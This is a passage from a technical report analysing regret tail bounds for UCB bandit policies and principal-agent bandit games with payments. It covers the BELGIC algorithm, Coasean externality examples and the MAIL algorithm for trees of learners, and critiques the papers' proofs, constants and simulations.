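where η is a tuning constant. The new bonus is larger by a factor of √(T/n), which is huge early on and shrinks to 1 by the end. The policy therefore explores much more at the start, but its bonus then falls faster.

To see the effect, write the new bonus as B/n and take two Gaussian arms with variance 1. Once the policy knows arm 2's mean well, it neglects the best arm after n pulls only if that arm's average is at least Δ + B/n too low. The probability of this is at most

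exp(−n(Δ + B/n)²/2) ≤ exp(−2ΔB),

whatever n is. In total, the arm's rewards have to fall short by nΔ + B, and a few bad ones at the start can't do that. With the usual bonus, the required shortfall is only nΔ plus a multiple of √(n ln T), which a single reward can supply with probability about a power of 1/T. Since B is of order √(T ln T), the new probability falls exponentially in √T when the gap is fixed. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove this type of bound for successive elimination by bounding two necessary errors separately and taking the geometric mean of the bounds, in which n cancels.

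The extra exploration also makes regret on easy problems almost as large as on hard ones. The bonus B/n falls to Δ after B/Δ pulls of the worse arm, so typical regret is about B for every gap that isn't too small. The worst-case bound on expected regret remains of order √(T ln T), as for ordinary UCB.

For two arms, the probability of regret above cT^a is at most exp(−Ω(T^(a−1/2))) for a between 1/2 and 1, where Ω hides a constant factor. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that no policy with worst-case expected regret of order √T, up to logarithms, can achieve a larger power of T inside the exponential. With K arms and a slightly different bonus, the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly like exp(−x/√(KT)) for large x. This single policy has a regret bound for every δ, and unlike EXP3-IX it doesn't need bounded rewards.

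The UCB policy also has an anytime version, which replaces T with t in the bonus. This version doesn't contradict Salomon and Audibert's theorem, because its regret isn't logarithmic. Successive elimination has no such version, since it may drop the best arm while t is small and can never bring it back.

### The trade-off formula

Standard UCB is consistent and has worst-case regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. The new policies have the same worst-case order and light tails, but no policy can be both light-tailed and consistent. Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2023) describe the intermediate cases.

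Let expected regret be of order T^α on the worst problem and T^β on any fixed problem, ignoring logarithmic factors, with α at least 1/2 and β between 0 and α. If P is the probability that regret exceeds a large x, the best achievable order of −ln P is:

| | Horizon known | Horizon unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Worst problem | the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and T^β | the smaller of x/T^(1−α) and x^β |
| Fixed problem | T^β | x^β |

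The lower row can be explained by comparing a problem in which arm 2 is best with a second one in which it is worse than arm 1. The paper proves that −ln P in the first problem is at most a constant times expected regret in the second. That regret measures how often the policy tries arm 2 when it looks bad, and hence how many misleading rewards it takes for the policy to miss that arm 2 is best. When the horizon is unknown, the same argument applies to a shorter run of about x rounds, which gives x^β.

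For example, let α = 1/2, β = 1/4 and T = 1,000,000, and consider a regret of x = 31,600. Both x/√T and T^(1/4) are about 31.6, while x^(1/4) is about 13.3. If all the hidden constants were 1, the probability would be about 2 in 10^14 with a known horizon and 1.6 in a million without one. The constants aren't 1, so these numbers only illustrate how much knowing the horizon can matter. Exploring more also loosens the bound on expected regret for a fixed problem, which contains T^(1/4) ln T instead of ln T and is therefore about 32 times as large at this horizon.

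When β = 0, the tails are polynomial again, because only the hidden logarithms remain in the exponent. Setting α = β = 1/2 gives the tails of the 2022 policy.

### The experiments

The 2022 paper tested the new bonus on two Gaussian arms with means 0.2 and 0.8, variance 1 and a horizon of 500, using 5,000 runs per setting. Always pulling the better arm earns 400 on average. The tests varied the bonus's scale, σ√η, from 0.1 to 0.8. Average total rewards for the UCB policies were:

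| Policy | Arms | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, usual bonus | 2 | 349.7 | 390.2 |
| UCB, new anytime bonus | 2 | 391.7 | 359.6 |
| UCB, usual bonus | 4 | 339.4 | 369.3 |
| UCB, new bonus | 4 | 371.1 | 309.7 |

The four-arm problem had means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With two arms, the usual bonus produced a clear cluster of runs with rewards around 100, which is what a player earns by always pulling the worse arm. The new bonus produced almost no such runs. At its best scale, its average reward also matched or slightly beat the usual bonus's best average.

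These results are encouraging, but the comparison favours the new bonus. An optimised Gaussian policy has a scale of √2, or about 1.41, so even at 0.8 the usual UCB explored only about a third as much as it should. Under Fan and Glynn's trade-off, its tail exponent would be about 0.32. The experiments show that the new bonus performs much better when the scale is far too small, but they didn't include a properly tuned UCB or one that explores twice as much. With four arms, a scale of 0.8 was also much too large for the new bonus.

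### Is it worth paying?

For two Gaussian arms with variance 1, a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, the costs are roughly:

| Bonus | Typical regret | Order of the probability of regret proportional to T |
|---|---|---|
| √(2 ln T / n) | 55 | T^(−1) |
| √(4 ln T / n) | 111 | T^(−2) |
| 2√(ln(KT³)/n) | 337 | T^(−6) |
| 2√(T ln T)/n | 7,300 | exp(−constant × √(T ln T)) |

If the assumed variance is correct, even the first step is hard to justify on average regret alone. With the anytime version of the optimised bonus, runs in which the policy pulls the best arm once and never again add only about 0.002 to expected regret, while doubling the exploration to prevent them adds 55. A company that runs thousands of independent copies should therefore keep the smaller bonus. An even smaller one might work better, because in Salomon and Audibert's simulations, with horizons of up to 100 million, UCB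 usually did better with less exploration than the theory requires for logarithmic regret.

Exploring more is worthwhile if the true variance might be well above the assumed one. If it is four times as large, the single-pull disaster has a probability of about 0.2% and adds about 1,000 to expected regret. Doubling the exploration cuts that contribution to about 18, while adding only 55 in exploration regret. In practice, this seems the best argument for exploring more, since few people know the variance and correlation of their rewards exactly. Someone who has only one run and can't tolerate a disaster has a further reason to explore more.

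The case for exponential tails is weaker at such horizons. With two arms, variance 1 and a million rounds, the bonus 2√(ln(KT³)/n) keeps regret below about 73,400, except with probability at most one in a trillion. At the same threshold, the 2022 paper's general bound for its new bonus with η = 4 only limits the failure probability to 87%. That bound is tighter than the union bound only for regret above roughly 181,000. Its constants are probably loose, and a smaller η would add less regret, but a principal who plans with proven bounds would do better with the polynomial tail.

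The new bonus also fits the window assumption badly, for the same reason as explore-then-commit. The policy alternates between the arms for about the first √T rounds regardless of the rewards, so a bound of the form C√t would hold only if C grew at least like T^(1/4) or the first window started later.

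## Paying an agent who is still learning

Scheid and colleagues' UCB agent does extra exploration, which increases its regret. The resulting tail bound may help the principal, who has to work out from a single run how large a payment the agent needs.

### A factory and a fishery

The setting comes from economics, where an externality is an effect of one party's decision on another party that no payment compensates, such as pollution. A factory that considers only its own profit produces until the cost of one more unit equals the price. The factory and its neighbours together would be better off if it stopped earlier, when that cost plus the harm the extra unit does to the neighbours equals the price.

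In the bandit version, the agent and the principal each choose one of K actions in every round. The agent's mean reward v(a) depends only on its own action a, while the principal's depends on both actions. Neither player knows any of these means.

Suppose a factory upstream of a fishery can use a dirty process, which earns it 0.6 per round on average, or a clean one, which earns it 0.5. The fishery earns 0.2 per round if the process is dirty and 0.7 if it is clean. Together they earn 1.2 with the clean process and only 0.8 with the dirty one, but the factory prefers the dirty one.

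### Why better learning doesn't help

Without payments, the factory learns to pollute. Let Δ be the gap between the agent's best and second-best actions, and let Δ_W be the least that the two players together lose in a round when the agent takes its favourite action. Every other action costs the agent at least Δ, so if its expected regret is R, it takes other actions at most R/Δ times on average. Scheid and colleagues conclude that

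welfare regret ≥ Δ_W (T − R/Δ),

where welfare regret is the expected shortfall of the players' combined reward from the best possible total.

For the factory, Δ = 0.1 and Δ_W = 0.4. Over a million rounds, the UCB limit calculated earlier for a gap of 0.1 is R = 1,105, so welfare regret is at least 395,580. A learner with a smaller R would bring this lower bound closer to its maximum of 400,000. If R grows more slowly than T, welfare regret grows linearly in T, whatever the fishery does.

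### The least sufficient payment

The economist Ronald Coase argued that the two parties can solve this problem by bargaining, provided that property rights are clear and bargaining costs little. If the factory has the right to pollute, the fishery can pay it to stop, and if the fishery has the right to clean water, the factory can pay for permission to pollute. Either way, they should end up with the action that is best for both together. Textbook versions of this argument assume that each party knows both parties' profits.

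The smallest payment that can get an agent to take an action is the agent's best mean reward minus its mean reward from that action. For the clean process, this is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A fishery that pays slightly more than 0.1 keeps almost 0.6 per round instead of 0.2.

The principal's regret is its shortfall relative to a principal that knows all the means and pays the minimum sufficient amount. Scheid and colleagues prove that welfare regret is at most the sum of the two players' regrets, because whatever one player pays, the other receives. If both regrets are sublinear, welfare regret is too, which is their online version of Coase's theorem.

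If the agent knew its mean rewards, the principal could learn from a single offer whether a payment was sufficient. *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (2024) studies this case. The principal's regret is then of order √(KT log T), according to *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024). A learning agent may refuse a good offer because it is exploring or has had bad luck, so the principal learns very little from one refusal.

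### What the principal assumes

Scheid and colleagues do not say which algorithm the agent uses. They assume only that its mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that it satisfies the three-parameter window bound, which they call H2. The full condition is:

There are constants C > 0, ζ > 0 and 0 ≤ κ < 1 such that the following holds for every window of t rounds within the horizon and every list of nonnegative payments, one for each arm. If in each round of the window the principal offers the listed payment for one arm and nothing for the others, then the agent's regret over the window is at most C t^κ with probability at least 1 − t^(−ζ).

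Regret here is realised regret with payments included. The principal may change which arm it pays for within a window, but not the amounts.

Read literally, H2 covers only payments fixed in advance. But the principal's algorithm chooses its payments after seeing how the agent responded to earlier ones, so its analysis needs H2 to hold for payments that depend on the past. The earlier proof for the UCB agent covers this stronger version.

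### Searching in batches

The principal's algorithm is called BELGIC, for "Bandits and Externalities for a Learning Game with Incentivized Coase". Its first phase uses binary search on the interval [0, 1] to estimate the least sufficient payment for each arm. The principal offers the midpoint for a batch of T^α rounds and counts how often the agent refuses by pulling another arm. If there are few refusals, the payment was large enough and the principal lowers the upper end of the interval. Otherwise, it raises the lower end.

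Counting works because refusing a good offer costs the agent regret. Suppose the offer exceeds the least sufficient payment by at least T^(−β), where β sets the accuracy of the search. Each refusal then costs the agent at least T^(−β), so if H2 holds in this batch,

refusals × T^(−β) ≤ regret in the batch ≤ C T^(ακ),

refusals ≤ C T^(ακ+β).

If the offer is too low by at least T^(−β), each acceptance adds at least that much to the agent's regret, so the same limit applies to the number of acceptances. For example, with C = 1, κ = 1/2 and a batch of 10,000 rounds, the agent's regret is at most 100. The factory then refuses at most 1,000 times if the fishery offers 0.2 for the clean process, and uses the clean process at most 1,000 times if the fishery offers nothing.

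To tell these cases apart, the limit has to be below half the batch. For large T this requires ακ + β < α, or

β/α < 1 − κ.

A slower learner has a larger κ, so the principal needs longer batches or has to accept a less accurate estimate.

The agent may refuse an offer within T^(−β) of the right payment any number of times. The principal therefore leaves a margin of T^(−β) whenever it moves an end of the interval, to avoid excluding the right payment. After about log₂ T^β batches per arm, the interval is at most 3T^(−β) wide.

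The printed algorithm also stops early when the number of refusals lies between the two limits. It then returns the interval from before that batch, which can be far too wide. If the first offer of 0.5 is almost exactly right, the algorithm returns the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the principal then pays more than 1. In the proof, such an offer counts as sufficient and the search continues, so the mistake doesn't affect the theorem.

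### Using the payments

In the second phase, the principal runs an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as UCB, on the K² pairs of its own and the agent's actions. The reward of a pair is what the principal earns from it minus the estimated payment. The principal offers that payment and, if the agent refuses, leaves the round out of the algorithm's data.

Paying only the least sufficient amount would leave the agent almost indifferent, and an agent can refuse very often at almost no cost when it is indifferent. The principal therefore adds T^(−β) and a safety margin of C T^((κ−1)/2) to the upper end of the interval. Each refusal now costs the agent at least the safety margin. Since its regret over the second phase is at most C T^κ, it refuses at most

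C T^κ / (C T^((κ−1)/2)) = T^((1+κ)/2)

times. Overpaying by the safety margin in every round costs the principal at most C T^((1+κ)/2), which has the same order in T.

The two costs differ by a factor of C, which is large for a UCB agent. Replacing C with √C in the safety margin would balance them. For ten arms and a million rounds, C is about 167, and this change would reduce the margin from 5.3 to 0.41.

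BELGIC needs C and κ as inputs, but not ζ. Upper bounds on C and κ are enough, although overestimating them increases the principal's regret.

### The regret bound and the role of ζ

Theorem 3 bounds the principal's expected regret. The printed version omits a factor of K that appears in the proof. With this factor restored, the bound is

B × [T^((1+κ)/2) + T^(1−ζ) + K(1 + log₂ T)(T^α + T^(1−αζ))] + 4T^(1−β) + regret of the second-phase bandit,

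where B is 3 + 2C plus the range of the principal's mean rewards. For a UCB agent, κ = 1/2 and ζ = 2. With α = 3/4 and β = 1/4, the main terms are:

| Term | Cause | Order for a UCB agent |
|---|---|---|
| T^α | The search itself | T^(3/4) |
| T^(1−β) | Inaccurate estimates of the payments | T^(3/4) |
| T^((1+κ)/2) | The safety margin and refusals in the second phase | T^(3/4) |
| T^(1−αζ) | Batches in which H2 fails | T^(−1/2) |

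The principal's regret is therefore of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √T against an agent that already knows its preferences. In their conference slides on this work, *Mitigating Externalities while Learning* (2024), Scheid and colleagues attribute most of the regret to waiting for the agent to learn.

The tail exponent ζ matters only through the probability that H2 fails. H2 fails in a batch of T^α rounds with probability at most T^(−αζ), and the principal may then lose order T over the rest of the run. H2 fails in the second phase with probability about T^(−ζ), which adds the smaller term T^(1−ζ).

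The value ζ = 2 is much larger than the theorem requires. With α = 3/4, any ζ of at least 1/3 keeps T^(1−αζ) at or below T^(3/4). Optimised policies for Gaussian rewards can have a ζ of up to about 1/2 when κ = 1/2, so their heavy tails wouldn't change the principal's rate, as long as they also satisfy the bound for windows that start late. But if the variance of the agent's rewards is twice what the agent assumes, ζ is at most about 1/4, and the principal's bound rises to order T^(4/5) even with the best batch length.

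*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the two-phase method from bandits to Markov decision processes, in which the agent's action also affects the next situation both players face. One example is an insurer that offers discounts to a client. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* extends the payments to trees of learners, where a matching lower bound matters.

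### Would a bound on expected regret be enough?

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose the principal knows only that the agent's expected regret over any window of t rounds is at most C t^κ, even when payments depend on the past. The principal runs the same search, but judges an offer sufficient if the agent refuses it in fewer than half of the batch's rounds.

If an offer is too high by at least T^(−β), the principal misjudges it only if the agent refuses at least T^α/2 times, which costs the agent at least T^(α−β)/2. By Markov's inequality,

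P(misjudging the offer) ≤ C T^(ακ) / (T^(α−β)/2) = 2C T^(−(α(1−κ)−β)).

The same bound holds for an offer that is too low. One misjudged offer can cost the principal an amount of order T, so, ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

T^α + T^(1−β) + T^(1−α(1−κ)+β).

All three exponents are equal when α = 2/(3 − κ) and β = 1 − α. For κ = 1/2, this means α = 4/5 and β = 1/5, so regret is of order T^(4/5).

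The second phase doesn't need a tail bound. If the search succeeded, the expected number of refusals is still at most C T^κ divided by the safety margin. This phase still contributes a term of order T^((1+κ)/2), which is never larger than T^(2/(3−κ)).

Inserting Markov's exponents directly into Theorem 3 would give a worse rate, about T^0.84. The safety margin would be based on the higher regret threshold that Markov's inequality requires, although the second phase could use the original threshold.

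Many analyses bound expected regret only over the whole horizon. Regret in a round is never negative, so such a bound also limits expected regret in a batch to at most C T^κ. The exponent of the last term becomes 1 + κ − α + β, and the best rate is T^((2+κ)/3), or T^(5/6) for κ = 1/2. The bound must still measure the agent's regret against the best arm under each round's payments, which a standard theorem for fixed rewards doesn't do.

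A tail bound for the whole horizon would do nearly as well as H2. Regret in every batch would be at most C T^κ with high probability, so batches of about 2C T^(3/4) rounds would be long enough for κ = 1/2 and an accuracy of T^(−1/4). The results for κ = 1/2 are:

| What the principal knows about the agent's regret | Principal's regret, up to logarithms | Power of T at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
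| Tail bound for every window, with ζ at least 1/3 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Tail bound for the whole horizon, with ζ at least 1/4 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Expectation bound for every window | T^(4/5) | 63,100 |
| Expectation bound for the whole horizon | T^(5/6) | 100,000 |

The principal can achieve sublinear regret without any tail assumption. At a million rounds, assuming a tail bound makes the power-of-T term in the regret bound only two or three times smaller, a difference less than the constants can vary between proofs.

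The rates T^(4/5) and T^(5/6) are upper bounds for this method, and a better method may exist. The calculation assumes that every misjudged offer adds regret of order T, but this isn't true of offers that were high enough. Suppose an offer is too high by δ and the principal wrongly concludes that it is too low. All later offers for that arm are higher, so the search normally moves back down to the misjudged offer, and the final overpayment is about δ per round. This mistake has probability at most 2C T^(−α(1−κ))/δ. Multiplying by δ gives an expected overpayment of at most 2C T^(−α(1−κ)) per round, however large δ is. For κ = 1/2 and α = 4/5, this adds only about T^(3/5) to regret.

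The principal makes a serious mistake if it settles on a payment that is too low, because the agent may then refuse it for the whole second phase. A principal that raised its payment after too many refusals would detect many of these mistakes. It might improve on the T^(4/5) bound, but proving this would require bounding how often unlucky agents trigger needless increases.

An expectation bound alone doesn't justify repeating the search and taking the median, because the same bad start could spoil every repetition. Liu and Ratliff do something similar, but for a different kind of agent, whose probability of exploring in each round has a known upper bound.

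### How long the game has to be

With the constants for a UCB agent, Theorem 3 is useless at realistic horizons. The table gives the values for ten arms, α = 3/4 and β = 1/4:

| | T = 1,000,000 | T = 5,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 167 | 176 |
| Batch length | 31,623 | 105,738 |
| Limit on refusals of a good offer | 941,000 | 2,711,000 |
| Safety margin | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Length of the search | 1.58 million | 6.34 million |

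With a million rounds, the bound on refusals from H2 is about 30 times the number of rounds in the batch, so it has no effect. The search also needs more rounds than the game has.

If the principal followed the printed rule anyway, it would judge every offer too low, because even a batch without refusals fails the test for a sufficient payment. The upper end of the interval would so stay at 1. After adding the safety margin, the principal would pay about 6.3 per round for any action, including the agent's favourite, which needs no payment.

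The limit on refusals falls below the batch length only at about 6 × 10^19 rounds, which would take about 1,900 years at a billion rounds per second. The proof requires the limit to be below half the batch length, which happens at about 2.6 × 10^22 rounds. If the principal's mean rewards differ by at most 1, the regret bound that Scheid and colleagues give for a UCB agent is about a billion at a million rounds, while a principal that never paid anything would have a regret of at most a million.

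These horizons are so long mainly because of the choice of α and β. The limit on refusals is below half the batch when T exceeds (2C)^8, so any constant in C is raised to the eighth power. A principal with a fixed horizon could instead choose an accuracy ε directly and use batches of (2C/ε)² rounds. With ε = 0.05, five batches per arm narrow each payment to an interval about 0.13 wide. For ten arms, this search takes a tenth of the game when T is about 4 × 10^10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent uses the narrower bonus from the earlier UCB proof, about 4 × 10^9 rounds are enough, which an advertising system could reach.

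At shorter horizons, the agent's exploration also interferes with the search. Suppose the search begins with an arm for which the payment is too high by 0.032, BELGIC's target accuracy at a million rounds, and the other nine arms earn the agent equal amounts. A UCB agent's pulls keep the arms' indices about equal. Ignoring noise, it accepts this offer only about 4,100 times in the first batch of 31,623 rounds, compared with about 2,500 times if the payment is too low by 0.032. The agent mostly refuses in both cases because its bonuses are still much larger than the difference between the arms.

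A principal who knew the agent's algorithm could learn something from the difference between 4,100 and 2,500. The principal can't do this from H2 alone, because H2 limits only the agent's total regret. An assumption that covers many algorithms doesn't let the principal use what is predictable about any one of them.

### The simulation

Scheid and colleagues simulated two firms with ten production levels over five million rounds, and averaged the results over ten runs. Firm 1, the agent, is best off at level 5, but the two firms together do best at level 8. Both firms ran UCB when there were no payments, and firm 2 ran BELGIC with UCB in the second phase when there were. They plotted how often firm 1 chose each level and reported that BELGIC moved firm 1's choices towards level 8.

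The printed profit functions don't match this description, because firm 1's profit rises up to level 10. The stated optima do fit if firm 1 earns 2x − 2x², where x is its level divided by 10, and firm 2 earns −16(x − 0.6)² + 8(x − 0.6), or zero if this is negative, plus a small amount from its own production. Firm 1 then earns 0.50 at level 5 and 0.32 at level 8, so a payment of 0.18 is enough to compensate it for moving to level 8. That move is worth about 0.96 to firm 2, which could therefore pay well over 0.18 and still gain.

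The paper doesn't give the values of C, α and β used in the simulation. They can't all be the theoretical ones for a UCB agent, since the search alone would then last 6.34 million rounds. A safety margin of 3.7 would also make every deal a heavy loss for firm 2. The simulation therefore suggests that the two-phase idea can work with smaller constants, but it doesn't test the guarantee. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the tail well. If each run had a 1 in 20 chance of going badly, all ten would still go well about 60% of the time.

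### Refusing on purpose

An agent that understood BELGIC could do better by refusing good offers at first. Suppose the fishery offers 0.5 for the clean process throughout the first batch of 31,623 rounds. By refusing, the factory gives up 0.4 per round, or about 12,600 in total. But the fishery then concludes that 0.5 is too little and later pays about that much or more, although 0.1 would have been enough. The factory recovers its loss after about 31,600 rounds of higher payments.

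H2 is meant to exclude such an agent, since refusing good offers counts as regret, but it does so only when batches are long enough. With C = 167, H2 allows a regret of about 29,800 in a batch of this length, more than twice what the factory gives up. An agent that refuses offers worth an extra 0.4 violates the bound only after about 175,000 rounds in a row. At a million rounds, an agent can therefore satisfy H2 and still deliberately mislead the principal.

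*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* gives this possibility as a reason a single learning agent is much harder to handle than a series of agents who each play once. Scheid and colleagues list long-term manipulation among the open questions in their slides. A tail bound with a larger ζ wouldn't help, because the factory's refusals stay within the regret that H2 allows. The principal would need a smaller C, or an assumption about what the agent wants over the whole game.

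## How regret passes up a chain of learners

A principal may receive payments from someone else. A restaurant might pay the fishery to catch a particular fish while the fishery pays the factory to keep the water clean. The fishery then has to learn from a factory that is still learning, and the restaurant from the fishery. In *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2025) start with a tail bound for the players at the bottom of such a chain and derive one for every player above them.

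### Payments in a tree

The players form a tree in which each parent has B children. Depth increases from 1 at the leaves (the players without children) to D for the player at the top. In each round, a parent recommends an action to each child and offers a payment for taking it. A player's mean reward depends on its own action and its children's actions.

In the earlier example, the factory earns 0.6 with its dirty process and 0.5 with its clean one. Now suppose the fishery can catch trout or carp:

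| Catch | Fishery, clean water | Fishery, dirty water | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Carp | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The fishery pays 0.1 for clean water, so trout is worth 0.6 to it and carp 0.4. The restaurant must therefore pay the fishery 0.2 for carp, which leaves the restaurant with 0.7. The best values for the factory, the fishery and the restaurant are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.9, the most the three can earn together. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues prove that the best values add up to the highest possible total in every such tree. With the right payments, players who each maximize their own earnings therefore also maximize the total.

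The algorithm is called MAIL, or COBRA in parts of the paper. A player waits for its children to finish learning, then runs a binary search for payments like BELGIC's. Finally, it runs UCB on all K^(B+1) combinations of its own action and its children's actions. It offers each child the estimated payment plus a safety margin of CB T^(−η), where η sets the size of the margin. The leaves have no children to pay, so they run UCB from the start.

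### Three sources of regret

A parent's regret is at most the sum of three parts:

- **Action regret** is the loss from choosing a worse combination of actions than the best one, assuming that the children comply and receive the least sufficient payments.
- **Payment regret** is the amount by which the parent's offers exceed those payments.
- **Deviation regret** is the reward the parent loses when children refuse.

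Suppose the restaurant offers nothing, but the fishery fishes for carp and offers the factory 0.15 for clean water. The factory refuses. The fishery's action regret is 0.2, its payment regret is 0.05 and its deviation regret is 0.2, for a total of 0.45. Its actual loss is only 0.3, because it doesn't pay the 0.15.

The paper's main assumption covers only action regret. It has four parameters, the waiting time W and the familiar C, κ and ζ:

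over any window of t rounds that starts after round W, action regret is at most C t^κ with probability at least 1 − t^(−ζ).

As in H2, the payment for each action must stay constant within the window. For a leaf, action regret is the same as regret, and the UCB result of Scheid and colleagues gives W = 0, κ = 1/2 and ζ = 2.

The restaurant only needs the fishery to respond to its offers by catching the right fish, even if the fishery overpays the factory. The safety margin is the same for every action of the factory, so it raises the price of all the fishery's options equally and doesn't change which is best. Leaving payment regret out of the assumption therefore keeps a regret term of order T^(1−η) from passing up the tree.

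### One step up the tree

The central lemma assumes that all children satisfy the bound with the same four parameters, and that β/α < 1 − κ, where T^α is the length of a search batch and T^(−β) is the accuracy of the search. The parent then satisfies the bound too:

| Parameter | Children | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | W | W + K T^α log₂ T^β |
| Constant | C | 10√(K^(B+1) ln(K^(B+1) T³)) |
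| Regret exponent | κ | the largest of 1/2, κ + η and 1 − β |
| Tail exponent | ζ | αζ − ln(4BK ln T)/ln T |

The waiting time grows because the parent's choices are unreliable until its own search ends.

The term κ + η comes from refusals. As with BELGIC, the safety margin limits how often the children refuse, here to t^κ T^η times across all B children. Rounds with a refusal count towards action regret because the parent learns nothing about the combination it meant to try. The term 1 − β comes from search errors, which differ between actions and can make the wrong action look best.

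The tail exponent shrinks from ζ to about αζ because, as with BELGIC, the children's bounds must hold in every short search batch. The logarithmic correction accounts for a union bound over all batches, actions and children.

The printed proof mistakenly replaces t^κ T^η with t^(κ+η), which is smaller whenever the window is shorter than the whole game. For κ = 1/2, η = 1/4 and a million rounds, the printed limit on refusals in a window of 10,000 rounds is 1,000, but the argument proves only the weaker limit of 3,162. In trees with four or more layers, the error makes the paper's search batches too short at depth 3. Batches of T^(1−1/d²) rounds at each depth d fix this without changing the regret exponents for the whole game.

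To apply the lemma repeatedly, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues set η = 1/(2d(d−1)) and β = 1/(2d) at depth d. The exponents are then:

| Depth d | κ | ζ guaranteed by the paper | Lower limit on ζ as T → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 0.938 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In general, κ = 1 − 1/(2d), and the guaranteed ζ above the leaves is 1/d. At depth 8, this guarantee allows a failure probability of about 18% over a million rounds. The longer batches would also help, because ζ would approach 1 + 1/d for long horizons instead of falling towards zero as depth increases.

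### Why an expectation bound doesn't fit the lemma

An upper bound of C t^κ on each leaf's expected regret over t rounds is not enough to apply the lemma. The proof relies on every child's regret being small in every search batch of the same run, which requires a value of ζ.

As before, Markov's inequality gives a ζ only at a higher threshold. For example, leaves with an expected regret bound at κ = 1/2 also satisfy a tail bound with κ = 3/4 and ζ = 1/4. The induction can start from this tail bound with new parameters, but the leaves then have the κ that players at depth 2 had before, and a much smaller ζ.

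One could also rewrite the lemma to assume and prove only expectation bounds. The probability of misjudging a payment would then add a term to the parent's expected regret, as in the earlier calculation for a single principal. This term can stay sublinear at every depth, so a tree of learners doesn't need the tail assumption for sublinear regret either.

Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use, raises a similar problem. It runs a bandit algorithm at each position in a tree of possible moves, and the rewards at one position depend on how well the algorithms below it have learned. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out that earlier work with a logarithmic bonus in effect assumed exponential concentration of regret at every position, which UCB usually lacks even in an ordinary bandit. They proved polynomial concentration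 for a class of bandits with changing rewards, and their result suggests a polynomial bonus. All the positions serve one program with one goal, so no payments are needed.

### How much regret an agent can force on its principal

Some loss at each step is unavoidable if the principal knows only a regret bound. Suppose the agent's regret over the game may be as large as T^κ, and the principal knows the least sufficient payment and offers p more than that, where p may change from round to round. Each time the agent refuses, it loses p and the principal loses 1.

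Call an offer cheap if p is at most T^(−(1−κ)/2). For κ = 1/2 and a million rounds, this is about 0.032. If the principal makes at least T^((1+κ)/2) cheap offers, or about 31,600, the agent can refuse that many. This costs the agent at most 1,000, which is exactly T^κ, and costs the principal 31,600. If there are fewer cheap offers, the agent refuses them all. In the remaining rounds, the principal overpays by more than 0.032 each time, or at least 30,600 in total. The principal's regret is therefore at least of order

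T^((κ+1)/2)

whatever it offers.

In the paper's proof, the agent may refuse thousands of offers in a row, which could violate a window bound. An agent that refuses every 32nd cheap offer avoids these long runs of refusals, and the principal still loses about 0.03 per round on average. The lower bound therefore also applies under H2, where it matches BELGIC's rate of T^(3/4) for κ = 1/2. This bound is for the worst agent that the assumption allows, so a principal might still do better against an actual UCB agent.

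If a parent's whole regret became the regret allowed to it in the next step up, each step would halve the distance between κ and 1. Starting from 1/2 at the leaves, this gives an exponent of 1 − 1/2^d at depth d. The paper's theorem guarantees total regret of order T^(1−1/(2d²)), up to logarithmic factors:

| Depth d | Iterated bound, 1 − 1/2^d | Paper's guarantee, 1 − 1/(2d²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
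| 2 | 0.7500 | 0.8750 |
| 3 | 0.8750 | 0.9444 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.9688 |
| 5 | 0.9688 | 0.9800 |
| 6 | 0.9844 | 0.9861 |
| 7 | 0.9922 | 0.9898 |
| 8 | 0.9961 | 0.9922 |

From depth 7 on, the guarantee is smaller than the iterated lower bound. The two are consistent because the lower bound holds for one step but not when iterated. Part of the regret it forces on a parent comes from overpaying its children, and a parent that overpays can still respond well to offers from its own parent.

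The theorem states that its bound holds with probability at least 1 − T^(ζ_d), where ζ_d is at least 1/d. The exponent is almost certainly missing a minus sign, because 1 − T^(ζ_d) is negative for any T above 1 and the proof uses 1 − T^(−ζ_d).

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues say that applying the assumption to total regret would give the exponent 1 − 1/2^D, which they call significantly worse. It is worse than the exponent in their stated theorem only in trees with at least seven layers. Their parameters give an exponent of 1 − 1/(2d(d−1)) above the leaves, slightly better than the theorem's. This equals the lower bound of 3/4 at depth 2 and is below 1 − 1/2^d from depth 6.

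### Who pays for the better exponent

The advantage in tall trees depends on players overpaying to benefit those above them. A larger safety margin makes a player's children refuse less often, so the player responds more reliably to its own parent, but the player bears the cost. At depth 3, the paper's choice of η = 1/12 gives the player a regret exponent of 11/12. Choosing η = 1/8 would lower that exponent to 7/8, but it would also raise the player's κ from 5/6 to 7/8, which would make its parent's problem harder. If every player minimised its own exponent, the regret exponent would be exactly 1 − 1/2^d.

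This matters because the players are assumed to be selfish. The paper proves that the efficient actions and payments form an equilibrium of the single-round game, but this doesn't make MAIL's parameters each player's best choice over the whole game.

If one could dictate the parameters, equal margins would be better for the top player. With η = 1/(2D) at every depth and suitable search batches, the same argument gives every player an exponent of at most 1 − 1/(2D). In a tree with eight layers, this lowers the top player's exponent from 0.992 to 0.938 but raises the exponent for players at depth 2 from 0.75 to 0.938.

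### Horizons and the 13-player simulation

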